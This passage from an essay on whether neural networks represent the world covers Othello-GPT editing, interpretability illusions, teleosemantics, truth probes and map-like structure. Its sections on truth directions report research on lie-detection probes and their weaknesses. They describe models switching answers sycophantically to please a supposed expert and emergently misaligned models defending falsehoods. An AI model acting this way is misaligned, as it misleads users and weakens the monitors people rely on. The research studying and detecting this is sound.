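The board does not account for everything the model does. If the model worked out the board first and then the legal moves, correct boards should appear in earlier layers than correct moves. Nanda and colleagues increasingly found the reverse from about the middle of the game. Most empty squares are legal moves late in a game, so a simpler calculation may be enough. Yet editing the board still worked in the second half of the game, with 0.11 errors against 1.99, so the model seems to use both the board and some shortcut. A state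 can therefore affect the output without being its only cause, and removing it might do little harm if the shortcut takes over.

*Emergent World Representations* also reported some benefit from editing a single layer, but more from editing several. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) compares the model's layers to scratch paper, where successive layers write and read the board at the same time. A single layer may then be enough for reading the board but not for controlling it. This complicates Harding's picture of a network cut cleanly in two, because later layers may use information that bypasses the edited state.

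Later researchers have reproduced and extended these results. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral, and found that they learned very similar features of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) still describes the model as first updating its representation of the board and then using it to predict legal moves. That description fits the early part of a game better than the end.

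Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, extended the editing experiments to models that had learned two games with different rules. In one variant, trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. The researchers edited the board while the model was playing this variant, using vectors from a probe trained on ordinary Othello. These edits worked nearly as well as edits with the variant's own probe, although the two probes' vectors were only moderately similar. The later layers apparently use much the same format for both boards. However, the researchers edited all eight layers at once, at a strength they had not fully tuned, so the edits may have been stronger than necessary.

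In another experiment, they kept the rules the same but scrambled which token stood for which square. They found a single rotation that converted the model's activations for the ordinary game into its activations for the scrambled one. When they applied it at any layer except the last, the model predicted the scrambled game's moves almost perfectly. The model used the board states in the same way in both games, but represented them along different directions. Geiger and colleagues needed a similar rotation to find their algorithm.

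Researchers have found other information in the model but have not yet shown that the model uses it. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) trained linear probes to tell legal moves from illegal ones and to identify which rule a move breaks. They also found that an illegal move tends to disturb the usual distance between the activations at successive moves, which let them detect illegal moves better than chance without any labels. They left it to future work to test whether the model uses this information by pushing the activations towards an illegal move and seeing what happens.

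Editing one square also doesn't test whether the model treats a position the same way regardless of which moves led to it. According to Cao and colleagues, a version trained on championship games treats the same position differently depending on those moves.

### Edits that work by the wrong route

An intervention can have exactly the predicted effect and still mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) raises this objection to swaps along a chosen direction in a layer. A tiny network with one input, *x*, and three hidden units shows the problem. The first unit copies *x* but has no effect on the output. The second is always 0, though changing it would change the output. The third also copies *x*, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The network therefore returns *x*, which reaches the output only through the third unit.

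Suppose a researcher thinks that the average of the first two hidden units represents *x*. When *x* is 1, the hidden units are (1, 0, 1) and this average is 0.5; when *x* is 5, they are (5, 0, 5) and it is 2.5. To swap the average from the second run into the first, the researcher adds 2 to each of the first two units, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as the hypothesis predicts.

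But the network never computes its answer this way. The swap took information from a unit that has no effect and used it to activate a unit that is normally silent. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and report examples in language models recalling facts or identifying who receives something in a sentence. The risk is greatest when researchers search for whichever direction gives the desired output, because the search can find one that works through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use.

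In a 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues argued that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations that most people would find intuitive and acceptable. Networks spread information over many units, so a direction that really carries a variable may well include a part that later layers ignore. Wu and colleagues also attributed the reported examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions.

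The reply gives a reason not to dismiss a direction just because part of it is inactive, but it does not justify the swap in the tiny network. A researcher can tell the cases apart by removing the part of the direction that has no effect on later layers and repeating the swap with what is left. In the tiny network this leaves only the second unit, which is 0 in both runs, so the swap does nothing and the output stays at 1. Swapping the third unit still changes the output to 5. This objection applies less to the Othello edits than to a direction found by such a search. The edits used vectors from probes trained to read the board, not to change the moves, and a unit that does not vary with the board does little to help a probe read it. An illusion is therefore less likely, but still possible.

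### When every network implements every algorithm

Sutter and colleagues (2025) raised a more general objection in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Causal abstraction allows a researcher to translate a network's states before comparing them with an algorithm. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated, then under mild assumptions every network implements every algorithm for its task. According to Geiger and colleagues' summary, the assumptions are that the network gives the right outputs, that it is large enough for the algorithm to fit, and that its layers lose almost no information.

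The experiments suggest that the problem also arises in practice. Sutter and colleagues used flexible translations to match a language model with random weights to an algorithm on every interchange intervention, even though the model could not do the task. Geiger and colleagues note that in other cases the translations were extremely hard to find, even with multi-layer networks trained to look for them.

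Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that performs the task with two pairs of objects but has no variable for whether the second pair match. One part computes whether the first pair match, but no other part uses the result. Another part computes the final answer directly from all four objects. The state for the first pair fails an ordinary test of use, since changing it has no effect on the answer. A suitable translation of this kind nevertheless makes the circuit count as an implementation of the algorithm with B₁ and B₂. To "set B₁", the researcher has to fix the unused part and also rewire the other part so that it depends only on the second pair, which means that much of the algorithm is in the researcher's intervention and not in the circuit.

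One remedy is to allow only simple translations, such as rotations and other linear maps, but this would exclude some genuine representations by definition. A later layer can read a linear direction easily, and Geiger and colleagues knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model encoded a causal variable nonlinearly. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences use nonlinear codes, and a linear test can easily fail because researchers chose the wrong property to test for, as happened with Othello-GPT.

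Geiger and colleagues leave the definition unrestricted. They accept that a network implements an algorithm even under a contrived translation, because the translation gives a researcher control over the network's output. But they hold that some of these implementations explain nothing. A good explanation should predict what the system will do on inputs nobody has tried, and perhaps after further training. If a child uses B₁ and B₂ to compare shapes and faces, and can tell up from down, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. A translation fitted only to the shapes and faces gives no reason to expect this.

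Given this reply, a test of use should also check that the translation works on new inputs. A successful swap on the inputs that a researcher used to find the translation is weak evidence, especially if the translation is flexible. Geiger and colleagues cite experiments in which variables found with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on altered versions of a task. For example, a model that can judge whether a price lies between two numbers should still be able to when the price is in Turkish lira, if it converts the new input into the same internal variables.

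## Being able to be wrong

A representation must also be able to misrepresent, which means representing something as true when it is false. The criteria of information and use do not explain how BERT could be wrong in this way about "waltzes". A state could vary with part of speech and affect BERT's verdict on every sentence, even if no fact determined what the state should have been at that word.

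This requirement follows from what representations are supposed to explain. Shea (2021), replying to critics of his 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science*, argues that misrepresentation explains why something goes wrong downstream, often in behaviour, and that correct representation explains why things go well. Bielecka and Miłkowski, in *Representationalism and Rationality*, give the example of Alice, a student who waits for the 9:05 bus to the university without knowing that the service was cancelled the day before. Waiting at that stop is unlikely to get her there, so either she is irrational or she is wrong about her situation. Nothing else suggests that she is irrational, so the better explanation is that she falsely believes a bus is coming. The argument also applies to animals without language, such as a dog that searches the garden for a bone its owner has already taken away.

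### The disjunction problem

A simple causal theory of content makes error impossible. Jerry Fodor pressed this objection in 1987 and called it the disjunction problem. It can be set out in five steps:

1. A state represents whatever causes it.
2. Cows cause a certain state in an observer.
3. On a dark evening, a horse causes the same state.
4. The state therefore represents "cow or horse".
5. The horse is indeed a cow or a horse, so the state is correct.

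The same steps apply to anything else that causes the state, so each apparent mistake becomes part of the content and nothing counts as an error.

The obvious repair to the first step is to count only some causes, but it is hard to say which. Choosing the most frequent cause fails because a nervous animal's predator detector may usually go off because of wind in the grass, yet it does not represent wind. Counting only causes under good conditions doesn't help either if "good" just means the conditions in which the state picks out cows. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply the objection to comparisons of activations across neural networks. Such comparisons can show that two networks organise their inputs similarly, but not why a state in either has one content rather than another.

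The related distance problem arises because a chain of causes connects the cow to the state. The cow reflects light, the light forms an image on the retina, and the retina sends signals to the brain. Each link causes the state, so the state might stand for the cow, the light or the retinal image. If it stands for the closest link, mistaking a horse for a cow in the dark again doesn't count as an error, because the horse may produce the same retinal image that the state normally follows. Correlation favours the closest link, since later stages can only lose information about earlier ones.

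### Function as an answer

The main answer is that a state's function determines its content. A heart pumps blood and makes noise, but its function is to pump, so a heart that stops pumping has failed even if it still makes noise. Similarly, a state can have the function of standing for cows and fail when a horse triggers it. Philosophers call this kind of theory teleosemantics.

Fred Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. A state can acquire this function during a learning period, when it comes to control one of an animal's movements because it indicates cows. If a horse later triggers the state, the state misrepresents the horse as a cow. But a horse in poor light would also have triggered the state during the learning period, so it is unclear why the animal learned to detect cows rather than "cows or dimly lit horses". Wu (2026) also objects, in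 *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, that a system can acquire such a function only if it is already organised to respond to indicators, so Dretske's account assumes part of what it was supposed to explain.

Ruth Millikan looked instead at the mechanisms that use the state, which philosophers call its consumers. When cells in a frog's optic tectum fire, the frog strikes and swallows. This feeds the frog only if food is there, so on her view the state represents food, and a frog that strikes at a pellet has made an error. Her approach also helps with the distance problem, because a pattern of light on the retina does not feed the frog. A follower of Dretske could still reply that the cells indicate small, dark, moving things, in which case the frog represented the pellet correctly but got no food. Function narrows the possible contents, but which ones remain depends on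 whether one looks at what produces the state or what uses it.

Shea's theory relies on task functions, which are outcomes that a system produces robustly because natural selection, learning or design has stabilised them. A state's content is whatever it must stand for to explain how the system achieves such an outcome and why it sometimes fails. Calling an outcome a success does not imply approval, since correct representations can help someone catch a falling child or stab a person in the heart. Shea adds that a system can have a task function without having representations. A frog whose brain has been destroyed can still wipe irritants off various parts of its body, possibly through a collection of direct reflexes.

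Some philosophers also require that the system be able to detect its own errors. Fodor noted that Macbeth sometimes startles at the mere appearance of a dagger but can find out that he was mistaken, while a frog has no way to tell flies from pellets. Wu likewise requires the failure to register within the system's own organisation, not just in an observer's judgement. This seems too strict as a general condition, since it would mean the frog could never be wrong about food. But systems that meet it have a more sophisticated kind of representation, and their error detection gives researchers better evidence of a state's content.

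### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson described a case that tests whether history should matter this much. Lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally produces a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a man. The duplicate, Swampman, walks and talks as the man would, but neither evolution nor learning nor design gave his internal states any function. If Swampman tries to milk a horse, theories that ground function in history imply that none of his states has misrepresented the animal, even though the same behaviour in the original man would involve an error.

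According to Landau and Keren, Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but says they acquire it once he interacts with his surroundings, learns from feedback and develops stable patterns of success and failure. The drawback of this reply is that two systems with identical mechanisms can differ in whether they represent anything. That is easier to accept if content is meant to explain a record of success and failure, since Swampman has no such record on his first day.

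A network version of Swampman would be a network whose weights came from a random number generator and happened to match BERT's exactly. If those weights stayed fixed, the network would never learn from feedback, and its states could acquire functions only if people kept using it because it worked. Real networks have been trained, so the difficulty is saying which functions that training gave them.

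### The functions of a trained network

A network's training objective is the natural place to look for what its output represents, but it can support more than one answer. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) imagines a network called SmartCredit that gives a woman named Lucie a credit score of 550. Its programmers trained it to bring its outputs closer to the scores that human assessors had given in millions of old cases. The bank tells Lucie that the number represents how creditworthy she is. Suppose the assessors had always marked down people from one district who in fact repaid their loans. SmartCredit's low scores for that district are errors if its function is to estimate creditworthiness, but correct if its function is to reproduce the assessors' judgements.

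Shea counts design as a source of functions, so the bank's purpose is a reason to interpret the final score as representing creditworthiness. That purpose is less helpful for interpreting the middle layers, because nobody designed their states for anything in particular.

Language models complicate this further because they are trained in several ways. Pre-training rewards predicting the next token of text that people wrote. Fine-tuning may then reward matching a set of labels, and reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards answers that people rate highly. Harding points out that these stages have different objectives and leaves open which of them supplies the relevant function. It seems better to ask which stage preserved each state, and what that state was doing at the time, than to choose the last stage for all of them, because the last stage may have left most states unchanged.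 Few experiments are set up to find this out.

Harding also leaves open whether learning within a prompt can stabilise a function. Suppose a prompt introduces "blick" as a word for red things, and the model goes on to use it correctly. Training never rewarded this use of "blick", and the weights have not changed. Perhaps training stabilised a general ability to pick up patterns from prompts, and the new state gets its function from that ability. Unless a state can get its function in this way or a similar one, no state could misrepresent what counts as a blick.

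Training a model to predict text doesn't imply that its states are only about text. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue that we can't infer how a system does something from what it was trained to do. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, yet humans track the truth in some domains because doing so improves their fitness. A language model might similarly track the truth because doing so helps it predict text.

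*Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, a 2026 conference paper from the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology (ESPP), describes three options for carrying theories of biological representation over to AI:

- **Apply them unchanged.** The paper considers this unpromising. Most of these theories rely on natural selection, which networks do not undergo, and training may not be the right kind of learning to ground functions. Networks also learn mostly from texts and photographs that people made, without direct contact with the world.
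- **Adjust them.** A theory could allow training to count as selection and allow indirect contact with the world. It would then have to show that training selected states for their relation to the world, and not for their relation to people's descriptions of it. SmartCredit raises the same difficulty.
- **Develop new theories for networks.** If these also relied on causal relations and selection, they would amount to adjusted versions of the old ones. If they did not, it would be doubtful whether methods borrowed from cognitive science still applied to AI.

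The paper finds adjustment plausible but unproven, and encourages philosophers to attempt new theories so that others can judge the results.

### Harding's correction test

Researchers can test for misrepresentation without first settling what gives a network its functions, provided they take the task and its scoring as given. In Harding's test, they change the state so that it carries the true label and check whether the output improves, whereas the ablation test for use involves removing information and checking for worse output.

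Let *p* be the true distribution over labels for an input *s*. An edit *a* to the activation *h(s)* must bring every plausible probe *g* closer to the truth:

D(p ‖ g(a(h(s)))) < D(p ‖ g(h(s))).

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. As before, the edit must not change other properties. The activation misrepresents the property if the edit improves the output.

For "waltzes", the true distribution gives "noun" a probability of 1, so D is −log₂ of the probe's probability for "noun". If a probe on some layer gives "noun" 10% and "verb" 90%, D is about 3.3 bits. The researcher edits the activation until the probe gives "noun" 80%, which reduces D to about 0.3 bits, and checks that the other part-of-speech probes also give "noun" a higher probability than before. The rest of BERT then runs from the edited activation. If BERT now gives a higher probability to "grammatical", the explanation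 passes the test. If the probability stays the same or falls, this layer's state for "waltzes" was not the cause of the error, although a state elsewhere might have been.

Harding distinguishes misrepresenting a property from not representing it. If the layer's activations carried no information about part of speech on any input, an odd reading at "waltzes" would not be a mistake about part of speech. The state can be wrong about this word only because states like it usually distinguish nouns from verbs.

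A practical weakness of the test is that editing the state towards "noun" might make BERT more likely to accept any sentence. To check for this, a researcher could find a bad sentence that BERT accepts because it misclassifies a verb as a noun. Editing the state towards "verb" should then make BERT reject the sentence.

A deeper limitation is that the researcher chooses the property and supplies the true label. Suppose the state really stands for "word that is usually a verb when it follows another verb", and "waltzes" is such a word. The state would then be correct, and the mistake would lie in how later layers used it. Changing the state to the value for a noun could still improve the verdict. The correction test can therefore find a state whose change repairs the error, but showing that the state itself was wrong requires a theory of content, such as Shea's.

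### Truth directions

The choice of property matters most when the property is truth. Researchers train linear probes to distinguish true statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", from false ones using the activation at the final token. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) defines the truth direction at a layer as the probe's list of weights, *w*. The probe estimates the probability that a statement is true as σ(*w* · *h*), where *h* is the activation minus the average activation and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1.

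A reliable truth direction might reveal when a model outputs a statement that it internally represents as false. But pre-training rewards a model for predicting what people write, and tracking what people commonly say helps with that. Herrmann and Levinstein explain that labelled statements seldom separate what is commonly said from what is true, because researchers can only label settled, unambiguous facts, and nearly all of these are also believed by most Westerners and easy to verify online. A probe could track any of these properties and get the same score.

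Popular misconceptions can help show whether an internal state tracks truth or common opinion, because only a state that tracks truth should mark them as false however often people repeat them. *HalluLens* (2025) describes TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions, mostly about such misconceptions. In the original tests, larger models tended to be less truthful. However, TruthfulQA scores a model's answers, and a model could repeat a misconception while one of its internal states marked it as false. Researchers would therefore need to run probes on such statements too.

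### Four standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that a state must meet to count as something like a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. All four come in degrees. They consider a separate standard for misrepresentation redundant, because any state that marks claims as true or false can mark one wrongly.

**Accuracy** requires the state to be right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs. Otherwise, the model's beliefs could not explain its success. Accuracy is not enough, though. Herrmann and Levinstein retested probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained in 2023 and found that they were over 80% accurate on a set of common facts, but only 40% to 60% accurate when the set included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

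An accurate label may also be the wrong thing to compare a state with. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a model may never have encountered the city of Bissau, in which case it has no belief about Bissau for a probe to find. Probes should therefore allow for statements that the model treats as neither true nor false. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses the model's own answers to define its "default belief", the position it consistently takes as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. The researchers sampled five answers to each question and discarded questions where the assistant disagreed with the facts. Discarding them suits a test of whether probes can recover what a model knows while it plays a character who denies it, but it also removes the cases where the model's belief differs from the truth.

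*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) applied truth probes to models' own answers. The probes seemed to track the model's judgement of an answer, which could differ from whether the answer was correct, and they helped predict whether the model would retract it. If so, the probed state can be wrong about the facts and still affect whether the model retracts a mistake. This is some evidence for the kind of error detection that Fodor said frogs lack.

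**Coherence** requires the state to be consistent with logic and meaning. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and it should mark a reworded claim the same way as the original. Researchers can test this without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the state should not mark both "even" and "odd" as true.

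Poulis and colleagues found that coherence depends on the layer. They scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on plain statements about cities were nearly perfect from layer 4. On negated statements, the same probes had an AUROC near 0 at layers 4 to 10, meaning they ranked almost every false statement above the true ones. A probe would do this if it detected that "Paris" and "France" go together but ignored the "not". By the middle layers, the probes handled negation well. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) attributes such failures more to the model than to the probe, and reports consistent truth directions only in more capable models.

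**Uniformity** requires one way of reading the state to work across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein include it because researchers want to use probes on questions whose answers they do not know. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others, but they mostly failed on sycophantic lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. To collect examples of such lying, the researchers asked a model science questions, asked them again with a note from a supposed expert favouring a particular answer, and selected the cases where the model switched to that answer.

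A single probe trained on all the data did work on sycophantic lies, so a general direction exists even though probes trained on one kind of truth miss it. Post-training seems to make that direction harder to find. For Llama-70B, probes trained on ordinary truths scored 0.74 on sycophancy before post-training and 0.62 after. This fits the worry about successive objectives, since post-training changed how the model encodes the difference between a sincere answer and a flattering one.

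Truth probes can also fail on harder statements. Poulis and colleagues tested statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on these, while one trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. For simple facts, the truth direction found with the question "Is the following correct?" in the prompt was almost perpendicular to the one found without it. A monitor built on one of these directions could therefore fail if the prompt is worded differently.

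**Use** requires the model to rely on the state as a person relies on a belief. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a researcher pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. A model that had recommended an umbrella for the rain should now recommend something worse, such as a newspaper. This is harder to test than use of the Othello board, where the rules determine which moves should change. A deceptive model would also do better with true beliefs, but its output would look quite different from an honest model's.

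Ying and colleagues found that uniformity and use can conflict. Pushing activations along a direction specific to one kind of truth raised the model's confidence in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while pushing along the most general direction slightly reduced performance. So the direction that best meets the uniformity standard may be one the model does not use to produce its answers.

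### Truth and what people believed

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tried to separate truth from the beliefs of a particular period. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical characters such as Darwin, and compared false statements that people of the character's time would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", with false statements those people would have rejected. They measured the truth probe's output on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

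After fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers, the model adopted the persona almost every time, but the truth probe's scores for the period's false beliefs moved only 0.05 towards "true". When challenged, the model defended those beliefs 14% of the time. The direction that separated accepted from rejected falsehoods was almost perpendicular to the truth direction, so the probe was not simply detecting what the character would say.

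This is good evidence that the probe does not track what Darwin's contemporaries believed, but weaker evidence that it tracks truth, because modern writers also say that the aether does not exist. Testing the probe on current misconceptions would be stricter. Sturgeon and colleagues warn that the probe may respond to how likely or coherent a statement is.

They found a much larger change in models with emergent misalignment, a broad shift towards harmful behaviour after training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as poor medical advice. In the Llama model, falsehoods such as denials of historical atrocities moved 0.28 towards "true". The model defended false statements 56% of the time when challenged, and reasoned from them 82% of the time. The internal state and the behaviour both went wrong, as we would expect if the state misrepresents the facts and the model relies on it. Harding's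 correction test could check this more directly by pushing the activations for these statements back towards "false" and seeing whether the model stops defending them.

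## Matching the structure of what is represented

A road map shows which towns are close together and which lie between others, and a traveller can work out a route from those relations. Many philosophers think some internal states represent in the same way, because relations among the states match relations among the things they stand for. This criterion may also help with the disjunction problem. A single state might respond to cows, horses in the dark and much else, but a whole arrangement of states seems to fit far fewer things.

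### Structural correspondence

A structural correspondence is a mapping from internal states to things in the world that preserves relations. Lee and Calder (2023), in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, adopt Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie's definition, which says that one system structurally resembles another if physical relations among its parts preserve some of the relations among the other's parts. O'Brien and Opie call this second-order resemblance because only the pattern of relations has to match. The states need not look like the things they map to, and the relations can be of different kinds.

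Suppose a network has three internal states, *a*, *b* and *c*, for three towns, A, B and C. In the network's activation space, *a* is at the point (0, 0), *b* at (1, 0) and *c* at (1, 3).

| Pair | Distance between the towns | Distance between the points |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10 km | 1 |
| B and C | 20 km | 3 |
| A and C | 25 km | about 3.2 |

The distances between the points come in the same order as the distances between the towns. If *d* is distance in the activation space, *D* is distance on the ground and *f* is the mapping from points to towns, then

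*d(w, x) < d(y, z)* exactly when *D(f(w), f(x)) < D(f(y), f(z))*

for any two pairs of points. The mapping preserves order but not proportion, since C is twice as far from B as A is, while *c* is three times as far from *b* as *a* is. It also depends on which point goes with which town. If *a* stood for B and *b* for A, the two longer distances would come in the wrong order.

### Newman's objection

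Bertrand Russell had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that any collection of things has any structure we like, provided it has enough members. For example, we can list the pairs spoon–cup, cup–key and spoon–key, and define a relation by their order on the list. The spoon, cup and key then correspond to the three towns.

O'Brien and Opie's definition excludes this trick because it requires physical relations. But a match can still be too easy to find. Any three points with three different distances correspond to any three towns with three different distances, because one can always pair the distances in order of length. Ten towns have 45 distances between them, so a chance match is very unlikely if the researcher has chosen the relation in advance. However, a brain or a network has many physical relations, including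 distances, angles, timings and connection strengths. Someone who searches through enough of them, and through enough structures in the world, will find meaningless matches.

### Exploitability

The usual fix is to count a correspondence as representational only if the system exploits it. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, draws two conditions from Shea's account. The first, causal sensitivity, is that the relations among the internal states affect later processing. The second, success relevance, is that the system's success at its tasks depends on how well those relations match the relations in the world.

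Shea illustrates a failure of causal sensitivity with neurons that differ slightly in colour. Their shades might happen to correspond to something in a person's surroundings, but nothing in the brain responds to the differences in shade. Williams adds a case that fails on success relevance. Distances in a frog's neural activation space might by chance match distances among asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain responds to those neural distances, the asteroids don't affect whether the frog gets fed.

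The three-town example can meet both conditions. Suppose a delivery robot at B has to drive to the nearer of the other two towns, and it chooses by comparing the distance from *b* to *a* with the distance from *b* to *c*. It correctly goes to A. If a fault moves *c* to within half a unit of *b*, the robot drives 20 km to C instead of 10 km to A. Changing the relation changed the robot's choice, and the choice was wrong because the points no longer matched the map. This kind of representation therefore also allows a natural account of error.

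In *Action Guidance is not Enough, Representations need Correspondence too*, Gładziejewski proposes that a representation must both guide action and correspond to what it represents. On theories that require only action guidance, a state represents food if the animal uses it to guide its behaviour towards food, so a simple internal switch that makes the animal approach would qualify. Gładziejewski finds such theories too liberal to meet Ramsey's job description challenge.

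### Place cells

The standard biological example is the rat's hippocampus, where each place cell fires mainly when the rat is in one location. Cells for neighbouring locations have strong excitatory connections to each other and tend to be active together, so the pattern of co-activation corresponds to the layout of the places. Several models of route planning propose that the rat uses this correspondence. In these models, the network runs offline, while the rat is not travelling the route, and activity spreads from cell to cell along the strong connections. The chain that reaches the goal's cell first gives the shortest route.

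Whether this is structural representation depends on details that the recordings do not settle. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp, in a review of Shea's book, distinguished three ways a rat might use its place cells, and Shea accepts the distinctions:

- The rat keeps a list of pairs of places it has moved between. Co-activation may have helped to build the list, but planning uses only the list. Each entry is like a short sentence, and no relation between cells represents nearness.
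- The rat plans by activating chains of cells and uses the time from one cell to the next as a measure of distance. A relation between cells now represents a relation between places, which makes this a structural representation, though each chain covers only one route.
- Activation spreads through a single large network that covers much of the rat's surroundings. Only this resembles an ordinary map.

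Shea concedes that much of the data he had cited on place cells fits the list equally well. The neuroscientist John Krakauer raised the more basic objection that there is little evidence that off-line activity in these cells causes the rat's choice of route. Shea cites supporting evidence from humans, published in 2020, but agrees that it is not conclusive. Place cells, the best-known case of structural representation, are therefore a useful illustration of the criterion but have not been conclusively shown to meet it.

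### Do thermostats have maps?

Facchin (2021), in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, argues that even an exploited structural correspondence is not enough to make a state a representation. He compares such states to receptors, detectors that reliably vary with some condition and trigger a response, which Ramsey rejected as representations. A gun's firing pin varies with the position of the trigger, but nobody thinks it represents the trigger.

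Facchin argues that receptors already have the features that are supposed to make models special. A thermostat contains a metal strip that bends more as the room gets warmer, so the strip's states over a day correspond in structure to that day's temperatures. The thermostat relies on this correspondence to switch the heating at the right time. Some receptors can also operate without their usual cause and respond to their own errors. Facchin concludes that if receptors are only links in a causal chain, so are structural representations.

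Lee and Calder offer three replies. The first is that there may be a further condition that maps meet and receptors do not, though they admit that nobody has proposed a good candidate. The second is that the existing conditions may be too coarse. The correspondence in a thermostat is much thinner than one that lets a rat compare routes it has not taken, and representation may come in degrees, with some unclear cases. The third is to accept that some receptors represent. Lee and Calder think this would not be a serious problem, since Facchin's receptors have several features that ordinary ones lack, and a single neuron that fires at a stimulus would still not qualify.

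A distinction in Shea's reply to Camp makes the second of these answers more precise. In some systems, a property of each state varies regularly with what the state stands for. For example, a stronger response may stand for a larger quantity. That alone does not make the relation between two states represent anything. The thermostat responds to how far the strip is bent now and never compares one bend with another, whereas the delivery robot has to compare distances between points. The answer is still incomplete, because an engineer could easily build a thermostat that compares an indoor strip with an outdoor one. Such a device would have a very poor structural representation, and it seems better to say so than to look for a condition that excludes the device.

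### Colours, places and dates in language models

In an early test of structural correspondence in language models, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, 2021) asked whether models trained only on text arrange colour words in a way that matches how people see colours. They used a survey in which 51 English speakers had named 330 colour chips. For each of the 18 most common names, they averaged the chips given that name and located the average in CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space in which distance approximates how different two colours look. They then took the activations of BERT and two similar models for the same 18 words.

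Much as with the towns, the researchers ranked the 153 pairs formed by eighteen colours by similarity in each space. Their score, Kendall's τ, is the share of comparisons on which the two rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree. When the colour words appeared in simple sentences such as "the skirt is red", BERT's best layer scored 0.24, which means the rankings agreed on about 62% of comparisons, ignoring ties. The correspondence disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours. But fastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector based on the words it appears with, scored 0.23.

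In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for a literal map inside Llama-2 models. They gave the models the names of 39,585 places, recorded the activation at the last token of each name, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from it. They did the same for the year of death of 37,539 historical figures, and for four other collections. They scored the probes by R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. In the largest model, R² on names not used to train the probes was 0.91 for world places and 0.84 for years of death, but only 0.36 for places in New York City.

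Gurnee and Tegmark saw that a probe could produce such a map even if the model recorded only which country each place is in. The probe could learn from its labels where each country lies and put every place near the middle of its country. To check, they left whole countries out of the probe's training. The average error more than doubled but stayed well below chance, and the probe tended to get relative positions right and absolute positions wrong. They considered this weak evidence that the model had its own spatial layout.

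Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis with fixed word vectors in place of the model's activations. Averaging the vectors of the words in a name gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. Vectors learned for particular Wikipedia articles, which avoid confusion between places with the same name, reached about 0.8 on both. On the same items, Llama-2-7B, the smallest of the Llama-2 models, reached about 0.9 for coordinates and 0.82 for years. Guessing the average position of places in the same country would score 0.96 for coordinates. When Barenholtz left out an entire continent, every method predicted its coordinates worse than a constant guess.

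Llama-2's activations do contain some geographic detail finer than country. Half the predictions made from them were within 760 km of the true location, compared with 2,450 km for the Wikipedia vectors. Barenholtz also removed from the activations everything that country membership could predict, then trained a new probe on the rest. Within countries, the new probe's latitudes still had a correlation of 0.55 with the true ones. Country membership therefore explains most of the R², but not everything the model has learned about where places are.

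### Why text contains maps

These layouts probably come from patterns in which words occur together. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, worked out how for simple word-vector models. Let *P*ᵢ be how often word *i* occurs and *P*ᵢⱼ how often words *i* and *j* occur near each other. For the months, they found that roughly

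*P*ᵢⱼ = *P*ᵢ *P*ⱼ *C*(gap between *i* and *j*),

where *C* falls as the gap grows. January and February occur together more than their separate frequencies would suggest, and so do June and July, by about the same factor. Karkada and colleagues proved that the learned vectors must then consist of waves around the year. The two largest components for month *m* are proportional to cos(2π*m*/12) and sin(2π*m*/12), which places the twelve months on a circle. Years of history, which do not repeat, form an open curve instead. The researchers found similar shapes inside large language models.

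Karkada and colleagues still recovered the circle of months after deleting all the co-occurrences between months from their Wikipedia statistics, because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. The time of year affects what people write about, so the use of many words reflects the calendar's structure.

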